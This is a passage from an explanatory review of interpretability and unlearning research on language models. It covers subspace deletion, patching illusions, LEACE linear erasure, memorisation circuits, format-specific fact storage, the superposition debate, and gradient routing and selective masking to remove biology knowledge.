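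This correction made the readout much more reliable. Scores here give the chance that the readout ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing. When the question was negated, the uncorrected readout scored only 0.504 at judging whether one statement follows from another, and the corrected readout scored 0.827. The uncorrected readout also worked well halfway through the network, where it scored 0.786 at judging correctness with the ordinary question and 0.783 with the negated one. Nine-tenths of the way through, those scores were 0.813 and 0.632.

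A judgement can therefore exist in the middle layers before the model has computed how to express it. The layers that Kean and Boix-Adsera selected are 61% of the way through Qwen and 44% of the way through Gemma, roughly where Jang and colleagues could read the judgement cleanly. The match is only suggestive, because the two groups used different models. Jang and colleagues also corrected the readout without deleting those directions from the model, and they do not claim that the result explains how the model computes its judgement.

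### A shared workspace and a single direction

Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, July 2026) describes a broader structure than the logic subspace. A global workspace is a shared store that many processes can draw on. In Kean and Boix-Adsera's account of the study, the workspace consists of a sparse set of J-lens directions, which represent things the model can put into words. The model needs this workspace to report explicitly on what it represents and to make flexible inferences, but not to parse text or make routine inferences.

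It is an open question which kind of inference a one-step syllogism requires. Kean and Boix-Adsera suggest comparing their subspace with the J-lens directions active during the task. If the two overlap heavily, the model probably processes syllogisms through a channel it also uses for other kinds of thinking. Treating the subspace as a separate module for logic would then be risky, even though removing it spared the control tasks they chose.

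Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, made the bolder claim that one direction in a model's activations mediates the balance between reasoning and recall. They collected questions that mainly need reasoning, such as school mathematics problems, and questions that mainly need memory, such as obscure facts. For mixed sets of questions, GPT-4o rated how much reasoning each one required. At a given layer, they averaged the activation vector at the last token over each group and subtracted the memory average from the reasoning average to get the direction. They could push a model towards reasoning by adding a multiple of this direction to its activations, or towards recall by subtracting one.

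Pushing Llama-3-8B towards reasoning raised its accuracy on GSM8K from 49.0% to 53.1%. Pushing it towards recall raised its accuracy on PopQA, a test of factual knowledge, from 33.4% to 35.6%. The largest gain was on the reasoning questions in MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic subjects, where Gemma-2-9B went from 29.2% to 44.7%. Mistral-7B didn't improve on a multilingual mathematics test. When asked how fast a sound wave travels if its frequency is four times that of a wave with speed v, Llama originally reasoned its way to v/4, but after a push towards recall it correctly answered v.

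These results show that the direction influences how a model approaches a question, but not that it contains the reasoning or the facts. A direction that only switched the model between two modes would give similar results. Hong and colleagues also chose the sign of the push according to the kind of question and tuned its strength on separate validation questions. In another test, they took 184 questions that Llama had answered wrongly and whose position along the direction did not match GPT-4o's rating. Correcting the position raised accuracy from 0% to 21%. But because every original answer was wrong, almost any change to the answers could only improve accuracy.

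Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence for separate components in *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*. They disabled the parts of Qwen2.5-7B that were most active in each kind of task. Disabling the recall parts lowered recall by about 15%, and disabling the reasoning parts lowered reasoning by about 14%, with little effect on the other ability in either case. But there were only 30 prompts of each kind, so each drop amounts to four or five questions. The location of the two abilities is also unclear. Fartale and colleagues describe recall as concentrated in early layers and reasoning in late ones, but the layers they consistently classified as specialised for reasoning were 1, 2 and 18.

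### How patching can create a pathway

Each of these studies tests a direction by intervening on it, so the results depend on what the intervention does to the model. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that patching a direction can change the answer through a pathway the model doesn't normally use.

To patch along a unit vector v, an experimenter projects the activation vectors from prompts A and B onto v, giving p_A and p_B. Adding (p_A − p_B)v to prompt B's vector gives it prompt A's value along v and leaves everything orthogonal to v unchanged. This can change the answer only if the two prompts differ along v and movement along v affects the output. But v can meet these two conditions through different components, with the prompts differing along one and only the other affecting the output.

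Suppose a component has only two dimensions. On the Eiffel Tower prompt its vector is (1, 0), and on the Colosseum prompt it is (−1, 0). The first axis distinguishes the landmarks but has no effect on later layers. The second axis would push the answer towards "Paris" if it were positive, but it is always zero, so Makelov and colleagues would call it dormant. This component therefore contributes nothing to the answer on either prompt. Now copy various parts of the Eiffel Tower vector into the Colosseum run:

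| Part copied | Resulting vector | Push towards "Paris" |
|---|---|---|
| First axis | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Second axis | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| Whole vector | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Diagonal, (1, 1)/√2 | (0, 1) | 1 |

The two prompts differ by √2 along the diagonal. Adding √2 times the diagonal direction moves the vector by (1, 1), from (−1, 0) to (0, 1). The difference along the first axis has now activated the second axis, which shifts the model's answer towards Paris. The model never uses this component to answer the question, but someone who tested only the diagonal would conclude that it stores the landmark's location.

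Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small. The model had to continue text such as "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to" with "Mary". Earlier research had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and that later heads use this signal to copy the other name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads but seemed to contribute little. Makelov and colleagues looked for the signal in that MLP and in the residual stream just after it, using distributed alignment search, which trains a direction to have the desired effect when patched. They measured how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. A 100% reduction removes the preference, and a larger one reverses it.

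| Place | Learned direction | Only the part that can affect the task | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP in layer 8 | 46.7% | 13.5% | −8% |
| Residual stream after layer 8 | 140.7% | 127.5% | 123.6% |

The MLP has 3,072 neurons but writes to a residual stream of only 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activity have no effect on anything later. When Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the learned direction that lay in those dimensions, most of its effect disappeared. Copying the whole MLP vector actually strengthened the right answer slightly. But in the residual stream, all three patches worked. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the layer had learned to carry the signal.

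They expect such directions to be common. Whenever one component passes information to another through the residual stream, any MLP between them is likely to contain a direction that appears to carry that information. The residual stream is a safer place to look because everything earlier layers add at a position has to pass through it.

### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom had developed distributed alignment search, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that a network's activations naturally vary along directions that have no effect on its output, so even a faithful direction will usually have an ineffective part, and finding that part should not discredit the direction.

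They illustrate this with a toy network that Makelov and colleagues had used. It turns a number x into the hidden vector (x, 0, x), then outputs twice the second entry plus the third, which equals x. Only the component (0, 0.4, 0.2) of the third axis, (0, 0, 1), lies along the direction that determines the output. Copying the activation along the whole axis from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1 changes the second run's output from 1 to 5. Copying along only that component changes it to 1.8. Judged by this drop, the third axis would be an illusion, although both groups accept that it carries the signal.

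The counterexample depends on the shortened direction having a length of about 0.45, but the patching formula assumes a length of one. Rescaling the direction to length one makes the output 5, and the third axis passes the test. Rescaling removes the drop in this network, whereas Wu and colleagues expected it to make the drop larger. The test is still of no use here, because the diagonal between the first two axes, which Makelov and colleagues constructed as an illusion, now passes too. The two candidates have the same effective part because the output depends on only one direction.

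Copying the whole MLP vector in GPT-2 had no useful effect, whereas copying the toy network's whole hidden vector works. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge another possible explanation, that the MLP contains two real signals that normally cancel. They consider this less likely because, by their argument, every MLP along the route should contain such a direction, and it would be odd for all of them to contain signals that cancel almost exactly.

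Wu and colleagues make two stronger criticisms of the experiments. The first is that patching the MLP direction changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a null result. A measure based on preference can show a large effect even when the answer stays the same. For example, if the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, about half the preference is gone but the model still gives the right name. Makelov and colleagues had already defended the measure in their original paper, arguing that three components with effects of that size could together reverse the answer. The second criticism is of a factual recall experiment in which Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Such a direction may simply produce the second fact's answer, and there is no reason to expect it to work for other facts.

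For isolating learned content from reasoning, what the model does without intervention matters more than the name. Someone who deletes a direction wants to remove something the model uses. In the two-dimensional example, the location of the Eiffel Tower reaches the answer through another pathway, so deleting this component entirely would not remove the fact.

### Which controls help

Kean and Boix-Adsera's subspaces are less exposed to this problem than a direction inside an MLP, because they lie in the residual stream. The search for them also started among the 2,048 directions along which activations varied most, although it could move away from them. Still, gradient descent optimised the subspace for its effect on the output, and keeping only a subspace can activate a dormant direction just as patching can. In the two-dimensional example, with μ at zero, keeping only the diagonal turns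 the Eiffel Tower vector (1, 0) into (0.5, 0.5), so the second component, which contributed nothing before, now pushes the output towards Paris.

Deleting the same subspace is a useful second test, but it isn't conclusive on its own. Deleting the diagonal leaves (0.5, −0.5), which pushes towards the wrong answer and could counteract a signal that reaches the output by another route. A strong push would drive accuracy below chance. In Kean and Boix-Adsera's experiment, accuracy fell to about 50% on all three sets of syllogisms, which is more consistent with the deletion removing a signal than with it creating an opposing one.

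Deleting random subspaces of the same rank shows how much damage any deletion of that size would do. This control matters most for large subspaces, since removing one or two random dimensions would probably have no visible effect. But a random subspace is a weak comparison for a trained one, because training can find an effective direction even where the model has learned nothing. Repeating the whole search in a layer with random weights, as Makelov and colleagues did, is a fairer comparison.

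Held-out examples guard against directions that work only for the names or facts used to find them. Kean and Boix-Adsera's templates and nonwords provide this check well within syllogisms. A held-out task would be a stronger test, and the closest they come to one is multi-step deduction. Keeping only the subspace did not fully preserve performance on that task, so a subspace that is enough for one-step logic probably can't support longer chains.

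### What linear erasure guarantees

Another approach chooses the directions from the data, without searching for an effect on the output. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) gives a formula for removing a labelled concept, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb, from a set of vectors. The formula uses a theorem about linear predictors, which score each vector by a weighted sum of its entries. If the average vector is the same for every class, no linear predictor can achieve a lower expected loss than one that ignores the vector. This holds for every convex loss, including the usual losses for training classifiers. Equal class averages are also necessary for this result.

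Many edits would equalise the averages, and LEACE is the one that changes the vectors least in mean squared distance:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − E[X])

Here E[X] is the overall average. The matrix W rescales the vectors so that they vary equally in every direction, P projects onto the directions correlated with the concept, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. For a concept with two classes, this removes at most one direction.

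Belrose and colleagues used it to erase parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from the input to every layer of several language models. They calculated the edits from the first layer to the last, because each edit changes what the next layer receives. In LLaMA-7B, the prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while erasing random subspaces of the same rank left it at 0.69. In Pythia-12B, the error rose from 0.62 to 3.20, which is worse than predicting each token from its overall frequency alone. Information about parts of speech is therefore easy to locate, but these models depend on it too heavily for an editor to remove it without affecting anything else.

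LEACE could also help test the verdict objection. Erasing only the linear information about validity at layer 22 of Qwen would remove at most one direction. If accuracy on syllogisms then fell as much as it did when Kean and Boix-Adsera deleted their subspace, the verdict alone could explain their result.

The guarantee covers only what a linear predictor can achieve on average. Suppose that, along some direction, verbs always have the value 0, while nouns have the value −1 three-quarters of the time and 3 otherwise. Both classes average 0, so LEACE makes no change. But checking whether the value is 0 separates them perfectly, and the raw value ranks a verb above a noun 75% of the time. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes the same general point about rankings. A transformer's layers are nonlinear, so they may be able to use information that a linear predictor cannot. Belrose and colleagues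 suspect that blocking every nonlinear method without damaging the vectors is infeasible unless one knows in detail how the data arose.

LEACE's guarantee also does not hold within every subgroup. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* points out that LEACE equalises averages over the whole dataset, but they can still differ among examples that share a task label. Belrose and colleagues' experiment on short biographies may show this effect. They measured the gap between men and women in how often a classifier recognised their true profession. Erasing gender from the vectors of BERT, an older language model, reduced the gap from 0.198 to 0.084. Retraining the classifier on the erased vectors raised it again to 0.158, even though no linear predictor could recover gender from the dataset as a whole.

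## The case that knowledge and reasoning share machinery

Merullo and colleagues removed most recitation from a model and kept its logic, while Kean and Boix-Adsera removed one-step logic and kept most factual recall. Testing which abilities survive a deletion reveals little about how a model produces a memorised answer. The model could look the answer up without reasoning, or it could reason as usual and then adjust the result. In the second case, damage to the reasoning would also impair recall.

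### Memorised wrong answers

To test whether knowledge and reasoning share machinery, Du and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on two tasks, replacing 5% of the training answers with wrong ones. They used wrong answers because a model could have either remembered a right answer or worked it out.

For the addition task, a four-layer model was trained on 40,000 sums of two four-digit numbers. Every digit of a wrong answer differed from the matching digit of the true sum, so correct addition could not produce any part of it. For the two-step task, an eight-layer model read statements about invented people (for example, Adam's mentor is Drew, and Drew has a crush on Helen) and then had to answer questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" The person in the middle, here Drew, is called the bridge entity. Of the 6,400 training questions, 320 had the wrong person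 as the answer.

Both models eventually recited nearly all the wrong answers and still answered nearly all new questions correctly, but they learned to reason before they memorized the wrong answers. By step 4,000 of training, the addition model gave the true sum for almost every corrupted example, although its training data never contained those sums. The data listed 3012 + 2473 as 7143, for instance, instead of 5485. The model began to recite the wrong answers only after step 5,000.

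Even then, the model often computed the true sum before producing the false one. Du and colleagues applied the unembedding step to the residual stream at intermediate layers and read off the first digit of the answer to each corrupted sum.

| Layer | Gives the true digit | Gives the memorised digit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 50% | about 10% |
| 3 | about 0% | about 100% |

In the two-step model, a linear probe at layer 5 identified the right person for more than 30% of the corrupted questions, compared with 5% for guessing. A much larger network with the Qwen2.5-0.5B architecture went through the same sequence on the addition task. When Du and colleagues supplied the true first digit of a corrupted sum, the addition model calculated the rest of the true sum almost perfectly, so the memory mainly controlled one token.

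A model might compute the right answer without using it to retrieve the wrong one. To test this, Du and colleagues removed the bridge entity from the two-step model's residual stream. They trained a linear probe to identify the bridge entity, projected out the directions it used, and repeated this until a new probe was right less than 10% of the time, which took three rounds at most. The removal did most harm to the answers to new questions, which depend on the bridge entity, but it also substantially lowered the probability of the memorised wrong answers, especially at layer 2. The model relied on working out who Adam's mentor was even though the wording of the question was enough to identify the memorised answer.

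The circuits overlapped too, and the circuit for reasoning was often a subset of the circuit for memory. Du and colleagues identified the circuits by estimating how much each connection between components mattered, then keeping the connections that preserved 99% of the behaviour.

This is strong evidence of shared machinery, but for an unusual kind of memory. The models already had a working method for every question whose answer they had to memorise, so altering the method's result was probably easiest to learn, whereas a fact like a phone number has no underlying calculation to alter. Du and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Huang, Yang and Potts, which found that word-for-word recitation builds on a model's general language ability. But that ability is broader than reasoning, and Merullo and colleagues' edit is a reason to doubt that recitation depends on logic in the same way.

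### Removing the memory without the reasoning

The dependence seems to be mostly one-way, with memorisation relying on the machinery for reasoning. In the addition model, one neuron responded strongly to sums between 2,000 and 4,000 and between 7,000 and 9,000. Its activation on 3536 + 4028 (7564) was 2.07 before memorisation and 0.18 afterwards, when the model gave the memorised answer, 6108. The neuron's overall pattern had become noisier but otherwise stayed much the same. Memorisation had stored an exception by slightly changing a neuron that the model also used for addition.

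Du and colleagues undid such changes by copying MLP activations from a checkpoint saved before memorisation into the final model, one layer at a time. This sharply reduced recitation of the wrong answers but only slightly affected addition, and accuracy on new sums returned to 100%. So memory depended on reasoning, but not the reverse. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to remove content without losing reasoning, and it fits with the finding that the memory circuit contained parts that the reasoning circuit did not.

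But the method is hard to apply elsewhere because it needs a copy of the model that has learned everything except the unwanted content, and someone editing a finished language model rarely has one. Without that copy, the stored exceptions are hard to find because the model spreads them out. When Du and colleagues disabled the attention heads that read the leading digits of the two numbers, addition got much worse and memory declined less. Disabling the heads that read the second digits harmed memory about as much but had little effect on addition. Each memory drew on several parts of the input, so disabling one set of heads did not remove it.

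### When a fact appears in one format but not another

Real facts may also be tied to the kind of question used to retrieve them. Elhelo and colleagues (June 2026) tested whether language models store each fact once, as a database does, and use the same entry to answer every question about it. They followed 230 facts through 105 training checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B, asking about each fact in six formats, including open questions, fill-in-the-blank, multiple choice and true-or-false, with ten wordings of each.

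Suppose a model can first fill in the blank for France's capital at checkpoint 20 and becomes competent at multiple choice at checkpoint 35. If both formats read the same entry, it should be able to pick out Paris in a multiple-choice question by checkpoint 35. In general, for a fact f and a format t, a single store predicts that

E(f, t) ≤ max(E(f, other formats), E(t)).

E(f, t) is the first checkpoint at which the model reliably retrieves fact f in format t. E(f, other formats) is the first at which it does so in any other format, and E(t) is the first at which it is competent at format t. Retrieval counted as reliable if the average probability across the wordings, adjusted for guessing, was above 0.6.

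The prediction failed for 47.9% of the 1,031 testable pairs of facts and formats, and for 50.3% in OLMo-3.1-32B. With stricter and looser thresholds, the failure rate stayed near 50% for the smaller model but ranged from 33.5% to 50.3% for the larger one.

These rates probably overstate the fragmentation. Elhelo and colleagues counted a model as competent at a format once it could retrieve a quarter of the facts in that format. A model with a single store of facts may still fail on the other three-quarters at that checkpoint because it is still learning how to use the store for multiple choice. Formats also differ in how much knowledge they require. Facts that the model could first produce by itself, as in an open question, usually carried over to other formats at rates of 40% to 90%. Facts that it could at first only select or judge carried over at rates of 3% to 42%, excluding carry-over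 to true-or-false questions, which was higher. A model can pick Paris from a list by ruling out the other cities, so some failures may reflect partial knowledge rather than separate storage.

### Separate components for the same fact

The better evidence comes from the components themselves. For each fact in each format, Elhelo and colleagues trained a mask, which is a list of attention heads and MLP neurons to switch off. The training combined four goals:

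- Necessity: switching off the components should reduce the probability of the right answer to chance.
- Sufficiency: if a placeholder such as "xx" replaces "France" in the question, copying in the components' activations from the original question should restore the answer.
- Specificity: neither intervention should affect other facts in the same format, or the same fact in other formats.
- Sparsity: the list should be as short as possible.

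They evaluated each mask on wordings not used to train it. The deletions for countries' official languages in OLMo-2-7B, described earlier, did little harm outside the targeted format. Copying the components' activations restored 69% to 102% of the accuracy lost to the placeholder. The method forced the masks for different formats to contain different components, but the masks barely overlapped even without this rule. Results varied more in Gemma-2-27B, where the drop on the targeted format was sometimes as low as 10%.

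It is less certain that each set of components *stores* the fact. A model could store the fact in one place and use a different route to the answer for each format. Switching off a route would block the answer in that format only, and copying the route's activations would restore it, because those activations already carry the answer. Elhelo and colleagues caution that a sufficient set may not fully encode the fact. Either way, someone editing the model who tests only one format could remove a route and believe the fact was gone.

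Some of the formats required two steps of reasoning. To name the capital of the country where the Kharga Oasis lies, for example, the model has to recall that the oasis is in Egypt and then that Egypt's capital is Cairo. Elhelo and colleagues trained separate masks for a fact when it was the first step and when it was the second. They scored how entangled each format was by averaging the share of target accuracy that survived the deletion, the damage to other facts, and the damage to other formats. A deletion that lowered target accuracy by 80% and did 4% damage to other facts and 6% to other formats would score (0.20 + 0.04 + 0.06)/3 = 0.10.

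Formats that required the model to produce the answer averaged 0.11, and those that required it to select or judge one averaged 0.21. Facts used as a second step scored lowest, at 0.08. The model therefore uses largely different components to supply Cairo at the end of a chain than to answer a plain question about Egypt's capital. This counts against a simple version of the entanglement view, in which recall and reasoning use the same parts. It is a bigger problem for an editor, who can delete the plain answer and leave the model able to reason with the fact.

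### Written reasoning finds another route

After the same deletions, Elhelo and colleagues also let the model write out its reasoning before answering (chain-of-thought). They compared these answers with its direct answers on questions about which country a landmark is in.

| Loss of accuracy in Gemma-2-9B | Direct answer | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Components for the format in use switched off | 20–72% | 12–30% |
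| Components for another format switched off | at most 8% | 11–31% |

When the model wrote out its reasoning, it depended less on the components for the format in use and more on those for other formats. A plausible explanation is that a model facing a multiple-choice question first writes that the Kharga Oasis is in Egypt, as it would when answering an open question, then finds Egypt among the options. The second row is weaker evidence than the first, because for each fact Elhelo and colleagues reported the result for whichever other format's components did the most damage when deleted. Picking the worst case exaggerates noisy results, and written reasoning is likely to vary more than a direct answer.

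This evidence is mixed on whether facts can be isolated. A well-known fact often has a small set of components that an editor can remove with little harm to anything else, which is more separation than the entanglement view would suggest. But each set covers only one way of asking for the fact, and nobody has a complete list of the ways to ask. Even if an editor removed the sets for all the tested formats, the model might still be able to use the fact in a translation, a story or a computer program. Similarly, Shone and Dunlap (2026) report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that most of the unlearning methods they tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge instead of removing it.

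### Several readable paths to one fact

A single answer can also depend on many neurons at once. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both what makes individual neurons fire and what they add to a model's output. They found that a model recalls a fact through several paths, and that an experimenter usually has to change many neurons before the model gets the fact wrong. These neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

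The neurons also had clearer meanings than much earlier research had suggested. In the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers.

But a neuron with one clear function can still help the model recall unrelated facts. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that pushes the model towards the word "John", both when the answer is John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and when it is the author of the fourth Gospel. Switching the neuron off to remove knowledge of hacking tools would also weaken the model's recall of the New Testament. Knowing what a component does is therefore not enough to remove one fact without affecting others.

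### The dispute over superposition

The extent of this kind of sharing depends partly on superposition, the storage of more features than a space has dimensions. In 2026 researchers disagreed sharply about how much superposition occurs in language models. If models pack unrelated features together wherever they fit, nobody can predict from the meaning of a piece of content what else deleting it will damage. An editor can at least anticipate the damage if models mostly group related features.

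The evidence for crowding includes *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, which Turner, Wu and Batson published in August 2026. They rewrote a one-layer transformer so that every pair of parts that could interact, such as an input token and a possible next token, had its own explicit connection. This turned 2.9 million weights into about 331 million connections. Removing the 70% of connections that least affected the model's output raised its perplexity by only about 1%, and removing 85% raised it by about 10%.

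The connections that helped the model still outnumbered its original weights. Turner and colleagues suggest that tens of percent of the 331 million connections helped, and even 10% would be more than 11 times the 2.9 million original weights. On average, each original weight must therefore contribute to many useful connections, and changing one weight changes all of them. No clean gap separated the connections that mattered from those that did not, so any cutoff would be somewhat arbitrary. Turner and colleagues call the comparison crude and expect that a better choice of parts would leave fewer connections to explain.

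In the informal essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argues that researchers misread the original evidence for superposition. Part of that evidence came from InceptionV1, an early image classifier in which a car feature appeared to spread into unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata and Chris Olah found this example in 2019 and took it as a sign that the network was storing the car feature among the dog neurons for later layers to recover. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination of dog neurons.

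The last layer of InceptionV1 had also seemed nearly impossible to interpret. Cammarata retrained the network with later improvements to its architecture, at the same size and on the same data, and found that 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Smaller versions saved space by using broader categories rather than by mixing unrelated things. For example, they had one neuron for all cars where a larger network had neurons for particular kinds.

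Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function. About 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. These figures come from preliminary audits, and Cammarata warns against relying too heavily on the overall score. They also depend on how one counts weak activations and what one treats as a single function. The neuron for the *Titanic*, for example, responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

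*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) provides more systematic evidence for this position. Switching off the 92.2% of expert neurons with the weakest activations in each pass through Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. A second model used short written descriptions of neurons to judge with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire on a given passage, as opposed to random text. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have unrelated roles. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had already found, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, that neurons give as sparse a description as sparse autoencoders, which are separate models trained to untangle activations into a longer list of features.

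A pseudonymous group, inneratom-ai (2026), replied directly in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*. They measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needs per token to keep the rise in loss to the same 2.9%. Across the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. They also found that Tigges and colleagues' rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B when the count includes the shared expert, a block that runs on every token and that the original test left untouched. The reply concerns sparsity, and inneratom-ai have not yet tested the claim that 90% of poles have one main job.

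Sparse activation on each token is a poor guide to whether knowledge is isolated. If every token used a random tenth of the neurons, any two tokens would share only a tenth of their neurons, but 50 tokens would together use more than 99% of the network. Real models do not choose neurons at random, so someone editing a model needs to know how much the neurons for one subject overlap with those for everything else.

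The two sides also disagree less than their titles suggest, because they measure different things. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that neurons can respond to several concepts without superposition, so finding another explanation for such neurons does not show how much superposition the model has. Turner and colleagues argue that even if we had a perfect list of features, those features would have to communicate through a residual stream with too few dimensions, which would create unwanted connections between them. These connections may hardly matter in an intact model. The one from "IN" to "utions", for instance, had about a thousandth of the effect of the strongest connections from the same token, because other parts of the model outweighed it. But an edit that removed some of those parts could let the unwanted connection take effect.

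If Cammarata is right, switching off the neurons most active on virology should harm immunology but not French grammar. If models instead pack content arbitrarily, some of the damage should be in subjects unrelated to viruses.

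## Training a model to keep a subject in removable parameters

After ordinary training, an editor may or may not be able to delete virology without harming immunology, depending on how training happened to arrange the network. A developer who controls the training can instead block some of the weight changes that each passage of text would cause, so that virology papers mainly alter a reserved set of parameters. The developer can later delete those parameters.

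The main alternative is data filtering, which leaves the virology papers out of the training text. Researchers treat it as the standard to match, since a model cannot learn from a paper it was not trained on. But filtering misses any virology text that nobody has identified, and a developer who also wants a version with virology knowledge, perhaps for a vaccine laboratory, has to train a second model.

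### Gradient routing and absorption

The general method is called gradient routing, and Cloud and colleagues introduced it in 2024. Ordinary training alternates between a forward pass, in which the model makes a prediction, and a backward pass, which finds the gradient for each weight and so determines how the weight should change. Gradient routing leaves the forward pass alone and multiplies gradients by a mask that depends on the training example. For example i, the gradient of the loss L at an internal value v becomes

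∂L/∂v = Σ_u α_i(v,u) × ∂L/∂u × ∂u/∂v,

where the sum covers every value u that v feeds into directly. If every α is 1, this is ordinary training. Setting an α to 0 stops the weights behind v from learning through that connection on example i.

Cloud and colleagues trained a model with 28 million parameters on simple children's stories. They wanted to remove what it learned from the stories that mention forests, trees or woodland, about a fifth of the total. They added neurons to some layers, directed learning from selected words in the forest stories into those neurons, and deleted the neurons after training. A few steps of further training on other stories repaired some of the damage caused by the deletion.

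When every forest story was labelled, removal by filtering survived retraining best. Gradient routing removed more than filtering when some labels were missing, even though the training program treated unlabelled forest stories like any other text. However, gradient routing worsened performance on the remaining stories, and this decline grew with the amount of text routed.

Cloud and colleagues attribute the result to an effect they call absorption. Labelled forest stories create features in the reserved neurons, such as one that helps predict "branches". These neurons are also active on unlabelled forest stories, where they already reduce the prediction error, so training changes the rest of the network less to learn the same thing. This explanation requires the reserved neurons to be active on unlabelled text. That is consistent with the result for DEMix, an older design that runs only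 one subject's sub-network at a time and showed no absorption in the same test.

Absorption also makes a subject's boundaries harder to control. In another experiment, Cloud and colleagues confined learning about the word "California" to one entry of the residual stream. Afterwards, that entry also lined up with the output directions for "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", none of which they had routed. This helps if the labels were incomplete, but removing the entry could also remove knowledge the developer wanted to keep, such as knowledge about Oregon.

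In a larger test, on a model with 700 million parameters, the separation was less clean. Cloud and colleagues routed 20 words, including "virus", "genome" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on biology text from WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, and by 1.94 on ordinary educational web pages. The deletion did at least as much damage to general text as to biology, evidently because much of the network had come to depend on the reserved neurons for other purposes. Biology was more affected only after 32 steps of repair on web pages and brief retraining on two of the biology texts, when the loss remained 0.18 higher on biology and 0.03 higher on web pages.

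### Selective gradient masking

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov et al., December 2025) addressed that dependence with selective gradient masking, which reserves some attention heads and MLP neurons in every layer for the unwanted subject. These are the forget parameters, and the others are the retain parameters. The developer sorts the training text into three groups and treats each differently.

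| Training text | Forward pass | Backward pass | Parameters that learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the unwanted subject | Whole model runs | Retain gradients set to zero | Forget only |
| Labelled as something else | Forget parameters set to zero | Ordinary | Retain only |
| Unlabelled | Whole model runs | Ordinary | Both |

When an article is labelled as biology, the model predicts the text with all its parameters, but training updates only the forget parameters. When an article is labelled as something else, the model predicts with only the retain parameters, which prepares them for the deletion. Unlabelled text trains the model normally, and the method relies on absorption to put most of the biology in the forget parameters. After training, the developer permanently sets the forget parameters to zero.

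Selective masking also blocks learning at a different point, by calculating every gradient as usual and then discarding those for the retain weights. Cloud and colleagues instead masked the gradients of internal values, which disturbs the learning signal for earlier layers and still lets some weights in the masked layers learn from the unwanted text. When Shilov and colleagues ran both versions on Wikipedia, the older one ended with roughly the same losses as a filtered model a fifth of the way through training.

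They also looked for absorption directly, in a small model trained on English and Spanish stories with Spanish as the unwanted subject. They passed test stories through the model as if they were unlabelled and measured the gradients relative to the size of the weights. The gradients from Spanish stories fell mainly on the forget parameters, as absorption predicts. In the retain parameters, however, both languages produced gradients of similar size, so gradient size cannot fully explain why little Spanish ended up there. Shilov and colleagues suspect that the direction of the gradients matters too.

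### Removing biology from a Wikipedia model

In the main experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million parameters on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia, 3.7% of which were about biology. They reserved 1 of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons in each layer for biology. They put all the articles that Wikipedia's own classifier labelled as biology in the forget group, a random tenth of the others in the retain group, and the rest in the unlabelled group.

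The researchers compared the result with two models trained on filtered text. The weak filter removed only biology articles, while the strict filter also removed articles on medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment. To make the losses comparable, they converted each one into a compute penalty. A penalty of 40% means an ordinary model trained on all the text would need 40% less computation to predict text on that subject equally well.

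| Compute penalty on | Selective masking | Weak filter | Strict filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 99% | 95–96% | 95–96% |
| Medicine, chemistry and environment | 38% | 7% | 67% |
| Culture, geography and history | 5% | −10% | −15% |

The filtered models have negative penalties in the last row because they used the training steps saved by leaving out biology to train on more text about other subjects. Shilov and colleagues report the general-knowledge penalty for masking as 5% in their results and 6% in their introduction, both for the same comparison with an ordinary model. The penalty is larger against a filtered model.

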